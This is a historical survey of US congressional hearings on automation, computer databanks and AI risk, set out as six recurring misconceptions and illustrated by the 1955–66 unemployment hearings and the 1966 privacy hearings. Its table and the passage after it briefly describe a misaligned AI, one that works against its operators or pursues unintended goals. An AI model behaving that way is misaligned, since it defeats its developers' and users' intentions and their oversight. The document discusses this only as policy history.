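# Congressional Hearings on Artificial Intelligence and Recurring Misconceptions about Risk, from the 1960s to 2026

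## How hearings work and how to identify a misconception in them

The United States Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, each covering a field such as defence, science or the courts. A hearing is a formal session where a committee takes written and oral testimony from witnesses and questions them. Since 1955 committees have held hearings on automation, government computers, missile-warning systems, autonomous weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) by name. Members, mostly without technical training, have had to judge where the danger in a new machine lies, and their judgments have sometimes not matched the evidence.

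The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes four types of hearings in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026). Legislative hearings gather information for a possible bill, and oversight hearings review how agencies carry out policy. Investigative hearings look into suspected wrongdoing. Confirmation hearings, which only the Senate holds, examine the president's nominees. The types overlap, and the formal purpose of each is to gather information the committee can use. The committee does not have to write a bill afterwards, or base a bill on what witnesses told it.

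### Witnesses, testimony and questions

Witnesses can testify only if they are invited. Staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, usually sends the formal letter. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide to arranging witnesses, notes that they may invite only people who hold one view. They may include a celebrity to attract the press, or have an expert testify after an opponent so that the expert can respond. If someone declines, the committee can subpoena them. Political scientists have measured how committees use this freedom to choose witnesses.

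In both chambers, the minority party's members on a committee can demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses they choose, though the Senate exempts its Appropriations Committee. They rarely make a formal demand, because the two parties normally negotiate a witness list. The House adopted its version of the rule only at the start of the 1971–72 Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). The minority therefore had only custom to rely on when it wanted to call witnesses at the House hearings on automation and databanks in the 1950s and 1960s.

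Senate rules require witnesses to submit a written statement at least one day before they speak, and individual committees usually ask for 24 to 72 hours. Committees seldom limit the statement's length but commonly ask witnesses to give only a brief summary aloud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The fullest account of a risk therefore tends to be in the written statement, which some members know only from a staff summary. House practice is similar. House witnesses from outside government must also disclose any federal grants and contracts, and any foreign payments, from the past 36 months that relate to the subject, according to Hudiburg's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

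Then the members ask questions. House rules entitle each member to five minutes with each witness, but an archived guide for House committees, *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, explains that in practice the five minutes usually cover a whole panel. With four witnesses, that averages 75 seconds each, including the member's questions. A witness who thinks a question rests on a false premise has to choose between answering it and using the member's time to dispute the premise. House committees can allow longer questioning, up to an hour divided equally between the parties. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees have set their own, some at five minutes.

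Members can follow up on what did not fit into the session by sending witnesses written questions for the record, and the answers go into the hearing's official record. Jamie Pleune, a law professor who testified before a House subcommittee on natural resources, received twenty-four of them, as Pleune recounts in the University of Utah's *Responding to questions for the record* (2023). The answers can take a long time to appear. The director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, testified on 18 November 2025, and the office's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing on Oversight of CBO* (2026) appeared on 30 January, more than ten weeks later. By then the press has usually stopped covering the hearing, but a written answer may still be a witness's best chance to explain a technical subject, since it can run to several pages and cite its evidence.

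### From testimony to law and procedure

When a House committee approves a bill, it must send a written report with the bill to the full chamber. Senate committees do not have to write a report, but they often do. The report typically explains the bill's purpose and the committee's conclusions. *Federal Legislative History* (Jester, 2025) notes that most bills stay in committee until the two-year Congress ends. A committee can also publish a committee print, such as a staff study or an account of its hearings, without a bill.

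Committee reports can matter long after the vote because courts and executive departments use them to work out what a law means, according to THOMAS, Congress's former legislative website. Duke Law's *Federal Legislative History* explains that lawyers normally regard these reports as the best evidence of a law's intent, ahead of hearing testimony, although neither binds a court. A witness's point therefore carries more weight if it reaches the report than if it appears only in the hearing transcript.

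A hearing can also influence agencies through spending bills. The committees that write these bills attach reports that give agencies instructions. The instructions lack the force of statute, but Aherne (2023), in *Appropriations Report Language*, notes that Congress generally expects agencies to comply and can make report language binding by referring to it in the text of the law. Answers to questions for the record can influence this language, according to Research!America's *QFR Backgrounder* (2026), a guide from an advocacy group for medical research. An agency can also change its own procedure after an uncomfortable hearing without being instructed to.

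Showing that a particular hearing had an effect is harder. *House Committee Reports* (Hudiburg and Davis, 2022) explains that, for many bills, the House now requires the committee's report to list related hearings and name at least one that the committee used to develop or consider the bill. This became a standing rule only in 2021, after a temporary order in 2019. For earlier decades, a historian has to compare the testimony with the report and the statute line by line. Even under the new rule, the list shows only that a hearing took place, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Some committees cannot report a bill at all. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party can hold hearings and issue subpoenas but has no legislative authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress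 (2025-2026)* (2025).

### Six mistaken views

Six beliefs about the source of danger recur in the hearings from the 1950s to 2026. The sentences in the third column are invented, and no member spoke them.

| View | The belief | An invented member | What is true in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile-machine view | Danger begins when a machine becomes conscious or malicious. | "Until one of these computers wakes up and decides it hates us, I'll sleep fine." | A machine that worked against its operators would be dangerous, and AI developers test for such behaviour. |
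| Outside-threat view | Danger comes mainly from intruders or foreign rivals, and not from one's own systems and their authorised users. | "Keep the hackers and the Russians out, and this network is safe." | Foreign rivals exist, and intruders do break into computers. |
| Programmed-obedience view | A computer does only what it is told, so harm needs a bad operator or a bug that testing will remove. | "The machine follows orders. Find me the fellow who gave it the wrong one." | Operators make mistakes, and testing removes many bugs. |
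| Human-check view | A person who approves the machine's output is a sufficient safeguard. | "An officer signs off on every recommendation, so I don't see the problem." | People do catch some of a machine's errors. |
| Jobs-first view | Any warning about advanced machines is a warning about employment. | "Doctor, you say nobody could control this system. How many of my constituents will it put out of work?" | Jobs change, and some disappear. |
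| Far-future view | The risk belongs to fiction or a distant time and needs no action now. | "This sounds like a fine subject for my grandchildren's Congress." | Some predictions about machines came decades too early. |

The member usually goes wrong by taking a sound observation too far. Few engineers would dispute that a human check catches errors, but the check may not be "sufficient", because a person with ten seconds and no independent information may approve whatever appears on the screen. Programmed obedience doesn't guarantee safety either, because a program can follow its instructions exactly and still do harm in a situation that its programmers did not foresee. The problem is greater with modern AI, since developers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules, and it may behave in ways that nobody instructed.

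Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or hating people, so members who hold the hostile-machine view could miss the problem while they wait for signs of consciousness or hatred. This view also combines easily with the far-future view, because a member who thinks that only conscious machines are dangerous, and that such machines are a long way off, would see no reason for Congress to act this year.

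The jobs-first view is more a habit of misinterpreting witnesses than a false belief about the world. A member who asks about unemployment at a hearing on unemployment is not showing this misconception. A member shows it only when a witness has warned of something else, such as loss of control over a weapon, and the member responds as if the warning were about jobs.

### When a belief counts as a misconception

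A belief is a misconception only if evidence before the committee at the time contradicted it or later events refuted it. Suppose a member says in March that a warning system has never failed. If a witness's written statement already before the committee lists two failures, that evidence contradicts the member. Now suppose the statement lists no failures and the system fails for the first time in June. If the member believed in March that the system could not fail, that belief was also false, but the member had no particular reason to know it then and deserves much milder criticism.

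"Evidence before the committee" covers written statements, spoken testimony, documents in the record and the committee's own earlier reports. This evidence depends partly on whom the committee invited. If no witness held the contrary view, a mistaken belief can go unchallenged, and only later events can expose it. Until 1995 members could also consult the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own expert agency on technology. If qualified witnesses disagreed and events have not settled the matter, the belief is disputed, and calling it a misconception would mean taking a side.

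A question in a hearing transcript is weak evidence of what the member believes. Staff often draft members' questions, and a member may raise a crude objection with a friendly witness so that the witness can answer it on the record. The evidence is stronger when a member asserts the belief, repeats it after hearing the answer, or writes it into a bill.

Hindsight distorts judgements about whether a statement was a misconception. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, so a warning that came true looks obvious and those that did not are forgotten. A single accident is also only weak evidence against a member who called accidents unlikely, though it refutes one who called them impossible. If a witness warns Congress that a system is unsafe and the agency prevents a disaster by repairing it, a later reader may conclude that the witness exaggerated.

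Famous cases are also misleading, because people remember hearings at which somebody said something absurd. Suppose, hypothetically, that committees hold 100 hearings on new machines, and that members show a serious misconception at 20 of them. Writers later retell 10 of those 20 and 2 of the other 80. A reader who knows only the retold hearings will find a misconception in 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. A few well-known exchanges can therefore show that a misconception existed, and perhaps that it came back decades later, but not how common it was.

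Some corrections must also be missing from the record. Staff sometimes meet witnesses before a hearing, and a good conversation there can correct an error before any member states it. Jester notes that subcommittees often debate and amend bills at length without a widely available transcript.

### Three tests of a correction

A correction occurs when a witness changes a mistaken belief. Three kinds of evidence can indicate one: members restate the point accurately, the committee adopts it in its report, or law or procedure changes accordingly. Applause and thanks don't count as evidence, since members thank nearly everyone.

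In an invented example, a benefits agency uses software to flag claims for denial, and a caseworker must sign each denial. At a House hearing, the chair says that no family loses a payment unless a person has signed the form. A witness who audited the system replies that the software was wrong on 40 of the 400 flagged claims in a sample. Caseworkers stopped 4 of those 40 denials and signed the other 36, because their screen showed the software's verdict but not the claimant's file. The chair has described the procedure correctly, and the check does catch some errors, but it is not a sufficient safeguard because it missed nine out of ten errors in the sample.

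If the chair then says, "So the signature means little when the caseworker can't see the file," the witness has passed the test of restatement. Even a sympathetic reply of "So we need more caseworkers" would be a failure, because extra staff looking at the same screen would sign the same forms.

Some months later the committee reports a bill on the agency. In its report, the committee lists the hearing, as House rules require, and praises the caseworker's signature as a protection for families. It leaves out the witness's point, so the correction fails the test of the report, even though the chair understood the point at the hearing.

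Meanwhile another member has asked in a question for the record how the agency could fix the problem, and the witness has replied in writing that caseworkers should read the file before they see the verdict. The agency redesigns its screen to show the file first. This passes the last test because the procedure has changed in the direction of the evidence. If Congress had instead passed the bill and made the signature compulsory, the change would have failed the test, because it would have written the mistake into law.

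A lawsuit or a newspaper investigation could also have led to the agency's redesign, and the dates alone would not show the cause. An agency memorandum citing the witness's answer would be much better evidence that the hearing prompted the redesign.

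## 1955 to 1966: automation hearings and the fear of mass unemployment

In October 1955 a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report held nine days of hearings on how automatic machinery would affect American jobs. The Employment Act of 1946 required the joint committee, whose members came from both chambers of Congress, to keep studying employment, production and purchasing power. *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the report that followed, describes the fifteen sessions as the first congressional recognition of automation. The press had already taken up the subject, and in explaining why it held the hearings, the committee remarked that the question of whether automation was a "blessing" or a "curse" kept appearing in popular magazines.

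The subcommittee heard 27 witnesses, none of whom represented the armed forces. Fourteen came from companies, including Ford and General Electric, and six from trade unions. The others included the Secretary of Labor and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had organised American research during the Second World War.

### The 1955 findings

One witness defined automation narrowly, as "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes". The subcommittee thought the new element was feedback, in which electronic sensors pass information back to an earlier stage so that the machine can correct itself, for example when a cutting tool wears down. A thermostat controls a boiler in the same way. For its own study, however, the subcommittee used the word to cover every new automatic or electronic process and rapid technical advance in general. This included both a mechanical arm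 in a car factory and a computer solving differential equations, and the subcommittee was interested in the economic effects of each.

No witness opposed automation, and union officials were as clear about this as managers. The unions wanted retraining, severance pay and help with moving for people who lost their jobs. The gloomiest forecast came from Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions. Time's *Automation*, an article on the hearings, reports Reuther's example of an automatic line for engine blocks, where 41 workers did a job that had once needed 117. At the same output, 76 jobs would go, and the factory would have to sell almost three times as many blocks to keep all 117 workers on the line. Reuther expected electronic controls to run entire plants and offices, and warned of mass unemployment and depression unless the government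 planned for the change.

Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, answered the next day at a Chamber of Commerce meeting in Pennsylvania, calling such fears "just plain silly". He pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79 per cent between 1940 and 1950, even as dial telephones spread, and that the number of accountants had risen by 71 per cent alongside electronic business machines. These figures show that automation and employment can grow together, but they are weak evidence that one caused the other, because the country went from the end of the Depression through a war and into a boom during the same ten years.

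At the hearings, most industrial witnesses argued that new and better products would keep people buying, and some foresaw a shortage of workers. Union witnesses were more inclined to expect a much shorter working week. The subcommittee was mostly reassuring. It concluded that automation would directly involve only a relatively small, if conspicuous, part of the labour force, and that it would not significantly affect most people in trade, finance, entertainment and government. It gave purchasing agents, shipping clerks, salesmen, actors and bus drivers as examples. The subcommittee also expected jobs for television repairers, garage mechanics and other service workers to make up for many of those lost in factories.

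The report discussed middle-aged workers whose skills might become obsolete overnight, and Altoona, Pennsylvania, where the railways' change to diesel engines had contributed to lasting unemployment. It urged companies to count retraining as part of the cost of a new machine, but said broad new economic legislation was unnecessary because the Employment Act was already law. It called the shortage of scientists and skilled workers "most disturbing" at a time when the Soviet Union was graduating engineers almost twice as fast as the United States.

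The subcommittee was writing in a prosperous year, when more than 750,000 additional people were joining the labour force annually. It said it would have to revise its reassuring judgement if automation reduced their chances of finding work.

### Unemployment and the return of the hearings

By then unemployment had begun to creep up. It was about 3 per cent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and its lowest point in each later recovery was higher than in the one before. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, reports that some people attributed this to the dramatic new machines of the 1950s.

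Congress returned to the subject several times. In 1960 the Joint Economic Committee, the same committee under a new name, published *New Views on Automation*, a collection of papers. That March a House subcommittee heard from federal employees' organisations about job security in agencies that were installing computers. The House Committee on Education and Labor's *Impact of Automation on Employment* (1961) records twelve days of hearings in March and April of that year. It runs to 793 pages, from which the committee produced a 23-page committee print.

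President Kennedy told Congress in May 1961 that large-scale unemployment in a time of prosperity would be intolerable. Four days later, he sent Congress the bill that became the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, according to Kremen's history of the law. The act paid to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to automation and technical change.

Whether retraining was the right remedy depended on why people were out of work. In the structural explanation, machines had taken the simple jobs, and the people who used to do them could not fill the new ones. The rival explanation was that the country was buying too little of what it could produce. Commentary's *Automation and the State*, an essay on the structural side, attributes this second view to the president's Council of Economic Advisers and objects that productivity in automated industries had risen just enough for them to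 meet normal growth in sales with fewer workers. If the government stimulated spending, the structural explanation implied that the least educated would stay unemployed, while the rival explanation implied that employers would hire them.

The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare considered proposals for a national commission on automation on seven days in November and December 1963. A Senate subcommittee under Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania held lengthy hearings in 1963 and 1964. Its last session, on 6 July 1964, appears in the committee's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). Clark opened that session with one other senator present, Jennings Randolph of West Virginia, and said automation and related forces were causing a revolution in the country's manpower.

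Luther Hodges, the Secretary of Commerce, suggested that some unemployment might come from too little new technology. He said the most efficient plants in the motor industry produced about three and a half times as much value per employee as the least efficient, and that a firm falling behind might close and eliminate all its jobs. He also asked whether the country needed an "early warning system" to alert industries and communities before new technologies arrived.

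Randolph had noticed that the government planned to spend $165 million on computers in the 1965 fiscal year, and asked the Bureau of the Budget how many federal employees they would displace. The Bureau's answer was 4,141 out of about 2.25 million, or fewer than one in 500. Its director added that, with few exceptions, agencies moved displaced employees to other jobs, often better ones. This was one of the few careful counts the senators received. It covered a single employer that was unusually reluctant to dismiss people, so it could not show what was happening in private industry, but it did not support the idea of a sudden collapse in employment.

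### Cybernation and the Triple Revolution

Other claims were far more alarming. John Snyder, the president of a company that made automatic machinery, repeatedly said that machines were replacing 40,000 workers a week. The Detroit Free Press reported in early 1965 that Snyder had no evidence for this. It said the same of Donald Michael, a sociologist who had invented the word "cybernation" and believed that it meant the end of full employment. Daniel Bell, another sociologist, told the newspaper, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it".

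Snyder's number is more plausible than it sounds. At 40,000 a week, machines would replace about 2.1 million workers a year, or 3 per cent of the roughly 70 million Americans employed in 1964. Output per hour of work was also growing by about 3 per cent a year, so the figure is close to the number of jobs that would have disappeared each year if total output had stayed the same. But output was rising, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people ended up unemployed.

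In March 1964, a group of activists, writers and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the civil-rights organiser Bayard Rustin, sent President Johnson and the leaders of both chambers the most radical version of the fear, in a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) used "cybernation" to mean computers combined with automatic, self-regulating machines, and believed that it would give almost unlimited production with less and less human labour.

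The committee argued that most people get the money to buy goods from a job, so when machines replace workers, fewer people can buy what the machines could produce. Factories then stand partly idle while people live in poverty, and still more people lose their jobs. The committee thought this had already begun. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent during the 1960s. The committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work, about twice the official number, because the statistics left out anyone who had given up looking. It calculated that private industry had by its own efforts created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added from 1957 to 1962, and it expected no significant private job creation in the coming years. It proposed giving every person and family an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

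Some people who worked closely with computers had similar worries. *On the explosion of automation* (1964), a short paper from the research organisation RAND, predicted that automation would eliminate many industrial jobs and called for retraining. The White House replied politely to the memorandum and mentioned that the president had asked Congress for a commission on the subject.

### The National Commission's reasoning

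Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 and gave it about a year to report on the decade ahead. Its fourteen members included Reuther, Bell, the economist Robert Solow and the civil-rights leader Whitney Young. Snyder was also a member until his death in April 1965. Thomas Watson of IBM replaced him, but took no part in recommendations about computers because IBM sold them.

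Paul Armer, a computer specialist at RAND, warned the Commission about the quality of the evidence. Armer (1965), in *Testimony Before the Commission on Manpower, Automation and Technology*, pointed out that a manager could not say how automation had affected employment in a firm, because nobody could change automation while holding everything else constant. He also rejected any solution that relied on society producing less.

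The Commission avoided part of this difficulty by looking at the whole economy instead of individual firms. It reasoned that a technological revolution large enough to abolish work must show up in output per hour. Output per hour in the private economy grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. It would double in 36 years at the earlier rate and in a little over 20 at the later one. The Commission called this a substantial acceleration but not a sharp break. Much of the acceleration came from farming, and the later rate outside agriculture was 2.5 per cent.

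The Commission then calculated how fast output had to grow to keep unemployment from rising. Output had to grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in the hours each person worked. For the years after 1965, the Commission expected productivity in the whole economy, including government, to grow by about 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent. Hours had been falling by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent a year. Output therefore had to grow by 4.3 or 4.4 per cent a year just to keep the unemployment rate steady.

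By this reasoning, slow growth in demand caused the unemployment of the 1950s. Output grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1953 but only 2.4 per cent from 1953 to 1960, just as the labour force began to grow faster. From 1960 to 1965 growth recovered to just over 4.5 per cent, helped by a large tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent. The Commission blamed the earlier unemployment on "passive public policy".

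The tax cut also tested the structural explanation. During 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the applicants they like best. Schooling affects a person's place in the queue, and total spending determines how far down it employers go. When employers needed more people, they hired workers with little schooling, whom machines had supposedly made useless.

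Workers were still displaced. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress wrote, and a person who loses a job in one place may be a poor candidate for work in another. Farming was the most serious case. Farm productivity had risen by 5.7 per cent a year since 1947 but farm output by only 1.4 per cent, so the number of farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million by 1964. Many, with little schooling and often facing racial discrimination, moved from rural poverty to urban ghettos. The Commission calculated that if non-white workers kept only their existing share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate.

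The Commission therefore recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families and public jobs for people whom employers would not hire. The income proposal resembles the one in *The Triple Revolution*, although the Commission rejected that memorandum's view of the economy. Five members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency. Two others, both industrialists, thought it included too little about the benefits of technology.

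### How the forecasts turned out

The fear of mass unemployment soon looked wrong. Employment grew by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, when *The Triple Revolution* had expected private job creation to dry up. The official unemployment rate kept falling, to an average of 3.5 per cent in 1969. The war in Vietnam contributed, as the Commission's chairman acknowledged in 1966. The memorandum could fairly be said to have foreseen this, since it had argued that military spending was hiding the true extent of unemployment. But job growth in the 1960s contradicted its main claim, that the economy could no longer find work for people.

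If members of Congress believed that machines were the main cause of high unemployment, they learned otherwise mainly from events. The tax cut came two years before the Commission's report, so the report can't have prompted it. Months after the cut became law, when unemployment had only begun to fall, Clark was still speaking of a revolution in manpower.

The Commission's reasoning held up better than its forecast. Its projections for 1975 assumed 3 per cent unemployment, because it expected the government not to let demand grow slowly again. Instead, a recession followed the 1973 oil shock, and unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent in 1975. Yet the country had about 16 million more jobs than in 1964, not far short of the projected 18.3 million. The Commission's conclusion that technology does not cause unemployment depended on sufficient economic growth, and it had noted that the economy had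 seldom, if ever, grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year for long, well below the rate its calculation required.

Some of these reassurances look weaker now. In 1955 Fairless cited telephone operators as proof that automation created work, but that occupation has since almost disappeared. The Commission expected manufacturing to employ 19.7 million people by 1975. Manufacturing employment came close to that figure only in 1979 and has since fallen by about a third. Economists disagree about how many of those jobs were lost to machines and how many to foreign competition.

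The occupations listed as sheltered in 1955 also look much less safe in 2026. AI can compare suppliers' quotations for a purchasing agent, process a shipping clerk's documents, answer customers in place of a salesman and generate film of actors who do not exist. Bus drivers have fared better, since a person still drives nearly every American bus. The 1955 subcommittee looked at office computers as well as factories, but it underestimated how much of the work of trade, finance and government consists of handling words and numbers.

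It does not follow that AI has already abolished these jobs, since it can do part of someone's work without replacing the person. Armer's difficulty also remains, because a firm that adopts AI also faces changes in interest rates, trade and customers' tastes, and no one can tell from its payroll alone what AI did. The deeper disagreement is about whether the Commission's reasoning still applies. More spending creates jobs if people can still do some of the additional work better or more cheaply than machines. That was plainly true in 1965, when a computer could not teach a class or repair a television. If AI learns to do new kinds of work as quickly as customers ask for them, firms could meet the extra demand with more machines, and the mechanism described in *The Triple Revolution* might operate after all. Economists who expect people to keep an advantage in some kinds of work can point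 to two centuries of experience, while those who don't reply that no earlier machine could take on such a range of tasks.

Autor (2015), an economist, observes in *Paradox of Abundance* that the fear of technological unemployment has returned repeatedly even as living standards have risen. He describes the danger as one of abundance instead of scarcity, because most people depend on their labour for an income. The memorandum of 1964 had made much the same point. It seems to have been wrong mainly about the date and the evidence, rather than the economics.

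### Employment as the frame for machine risk

From 1955 to 1966, Congress discussed powerful machines mainly as a question about work, in large part because of the committees that held the hearings. The 1955 subcommittee existed because of an employment law, and labour committees ran the main hearings of 1961 and 1963–64. They called company managers, union leaders and economists, who gave evidence about jobs.

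The hearings touched on military technology, but their focus remained employment. The 1955 subcommittee called technology's part in national defence "important and overwhelming", but said it had considered defence uses only indirectly because its parent committee was mainly interested in civilian employment. In 1964 Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, told senators in a written statement that there would be no guided missiles without computers, then immediately turned to the drudgery that computers could spare people. According to the table that Randolph obtained, the Defense Department's computers would displace 2,050 employees. Clark wanted the new commission to look at disarmament, partly because of its effect on employment.

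Critics outside Congress also focused more on the economic effects of automation than on weapons. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution said that weaponry, the second of its three revolutions, could "obliterate civilization". It called peace the supreme issue but devoted nearly all of its memorandum to cybernation and incomes. Howard Bowen, the National Commission's chairman, listed the fear of nuclear annihilation among the public's worries about technology, but thought that unemployment was perhaps the worry most responsible for the Commission's existence.

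These inquiries therefore produced little about how a machine might fail, although the feedback principle could have led them to the subject. A machine that corrects itself acts on what its sensors report, so a faulty sensor can make it correct in the wrong direction, perhaps faster than an operator can notice. Such an error ruins engine blocks in a factory but could do much more harm in a missile-warning system, where someone would need to ask who could stop it and how much time they would have. Answering those questions required military officers and engineers as witnesses, and a committee with authority over defence.

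The jobs-first view began as a sensible way to divide work between committees. Legislators later applied it to other dangers. In 2023, for example, a senator took a witness's written warning about human survival to be about jobs. No document proves that the automation hearings caused this later habit, and members of Congress might have developed it anyway, since they constantly hear about jobs from their constituents.

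## 1966 to 1974: government databanks and the computer as a threat to privacy

By 1965, twenty federal agencies held over 600 major sets of data on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 magnetic tapes. Scholars often could not find out what existed, and agencies sometimes destroyed their raw data after publishing their own tables. In April 1965, a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale proposed a national data centre that would preserve the data and open it to researchers inside and outside government (Kraus 2013, *Statistical Déjà Vu*).

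The president's Bureau of the Budget asked a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to review the idea. Dunn thought the main trouble was that agencies arranged and coded their records differently. A researcher studying whether a training course had raised people's earnings, for example, would have to connect one agency's record of the course with another's record of income. Dunn wanted common standards to make such connections possible. *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center* (Yorsz, 1976) says that most files could then stay where they were, since tapes were easy to carry.

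Dunn also suggested gathering 9,000 tapes before agencies threw them away, and said the Bureau could probably pay for this from contingency funds, without asking Congress. Members took the tapes for the start of one enormous national file. They paid much less attention to the common standards, which would have made it easier to combine records about a person even if nobody built a centre.

### The Gallagher hearings

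Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired a three-member House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy. It heard eight witnesses on "The Computer and Invasion of Privacy" from 26 to 28 July 1966. In opening remarks, Gallagher said that the government's scattered records were already alarming, and called the idea of having them "neatly bundled together" appalling. Frank Horton, a New York Republican, feared that computers would treat people as machines and choose their schooling, their jobs and "even the girl we marry".

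Horton's remark comes near the hostile-machine view, but Gallagher was worried about an unscrupulous or overzealous official who could trace a statistic back to a person. The first witness, the writer Vance Packard, agreed, and guessed that an American Big Brother would be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, described the forms that professors fill in about students who apply for jobs. An employer can telephone the professor and ask what a harsh comment meant. In a central file, the comment would still be there ten years later with nobody to explain it, and people would tend to believe it because it came from a computer.

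The statisticians were unprepared for questions about privacy. When Gallagher asked why neither Ruggles's report nor Dunn's discussed it, Raymond Bowman of the Bureau of the Budget replied that everyone working on the subject had taken it for granted: "it didn't get mentioned. I am very sorry." Bowman said the centre would hold statistical records and no intelligence files, but could not explain the difference to the members' satisfaction. Dunn explained it better, saying that a statistical system produces totals and averages, while an intelligence system produces facts about a named person. But Ruggles then had to explain that even a statistical file needs names or identifying numbers to match a person's tax record with the same person's census record, which to many members made it an intelligence file.

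It is still debatable whether the members were mistaken. The evidence contradicted them when they spoke of police and medical files, which the planners had never meant to include. Gallagher later answered that the concern was "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". Nobody built the centre, so that concern was never tested. The planners relied on the Census Bureau's record of keeping answers confidential, which Dunn called phenomenally successful. Historians have since found that in 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, under a wartime law that had suspended the usual protection. It was therefore reasonable for Gallagher to worry about what a later government might do.

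### Baran's testimony

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND who had designed communication networks to survive a nuclear attack, testified on the last day. He was less concerned about the proposed centre than about what computer users were already building. He said the danger to privacy could come from "a multiplicity of large, remote-access computer systems, if interconnected" (quoted in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, 2022). Remote access let many people use one computer over telephone lines, which could also connect computers to each other.

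In a talk the following year, *Remarks on the Question of Privacy Raised by the Automation of Mental Health Records*, Baran (1967) argued that systems would be interconnected "for both economy and performance" and would at first lack safeguards to match the sensitivity of what they held. Suppose that a hospital, an employer and a police department each buy a computer. The employer finds it cheaper to look up an applicant's health on the hospital's computer than to arrange an examination, and the police find it quicker to get an address from the employer's computer. Each connection saves money or time for the people who make it, but after enough of them, anyone with access to one system can piece together much of a person's life.

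Together, Baran's statements of 1966 and 1967 describe how a national databank could come about without anyone deciding to create it. To prevent that, Congress would need rules about who could request what information from which system. Voting down a central tape archive would not be enough. The people building the systems had little reason to write such rules themselves. Baran argued in *On the Engineer's Responsibility in Protecting Privacy* that engineers learn to carry out a task as cheaply as possible and so too often ignored privacy.

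Baran told the subcommittee that the computer industry should build in safeguards before the government forced it to. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) reproduces the ones he listed. Communication lines carrying embarrassing data should have simple encryption, just strong enough to make eavesdropping a waste of time. Computers should never store files in fully readable form. Outside auditors should make random checks of the programs that handle files, in case a programmer had left a "secret door". The system should verify and record where each request came from. It should also alert a human operator when one file attracted too many inquiries, or when one source asked about an unusual number of files. Auditors should review the requests and report suspected misuse to the authorities. Before separate systems were widely connected, somebody should work out precise ground rules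 for questions from one system to another.

Baran meant only some of these measures for intruders. The audits and logs would also catch misuse by programmers, clerks and officials who were authorized to use the machine. In 1966, he was therefore already contradicting the view that the threat came from outsiders. That view dominated a hearing in 1983, when intruders became Congress's main worry about computers.

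Horton then asked whether Congress could require a computer that produced only statistics and was foolproof in protecting individuals. "'Foolproof' is a rough word," Baran answered. If the users knew in advance every question they would want to ask, he said, the computer could perhaps keep only the totals. Otherwise it had to keep the raw records, and engineers could make those difficult but not impossible to access.

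Statistics can also reveal information about individuals. In an invented example, a researcher asks for the combined income of a town's ten doctors and gets $200,000, then asks for the combined income of the nine doctors over 35 and gets $182,000. Subtraction gives the income of the tenth doctor, $18,000. The technical witnesses described programs that could check for such a series of questions. Yorsz reports that they also told the members that a clever programmer with access and enough time could defeat any protection. Baran thought the practical aim was to make a break-in cost more than the information was worth.

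Horton correctly concluded that any law would depend heavily on the state of the art, and that nobody yet knew enough to protect individuals in computerised systems. Baran agreed, and added that future computers might be 10,000 times as powerful. This exchange passes the test of restatement on the limits of technical protection. The members were slower to take up the point about connections. Gallagher's list of five dangers in April 1967 included errors in the data, misuse by staff and misuse from a distance, but all five were dangers of the proposed centre.

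### The end of the data centre

The press was almost unanimously hostile to the proposal, and the New York Times wrote of an "Orwellian nightmare". In March 1967 Gallagher announced that the Bureau of the Budget would take no further action until it had fully studied the consequences. Yorsz thinks the proposal reached Congress too early, before its supporters had agreed on what they wanted, but doubts that more time would have saved it. The proposal's only supporter in Congress was the Joint Economic Committee, whose predecessor had held the automation hearings of 1955. In August 1967 the committee called for a national statistical centre because the existing statistics did not meet the country's needs.

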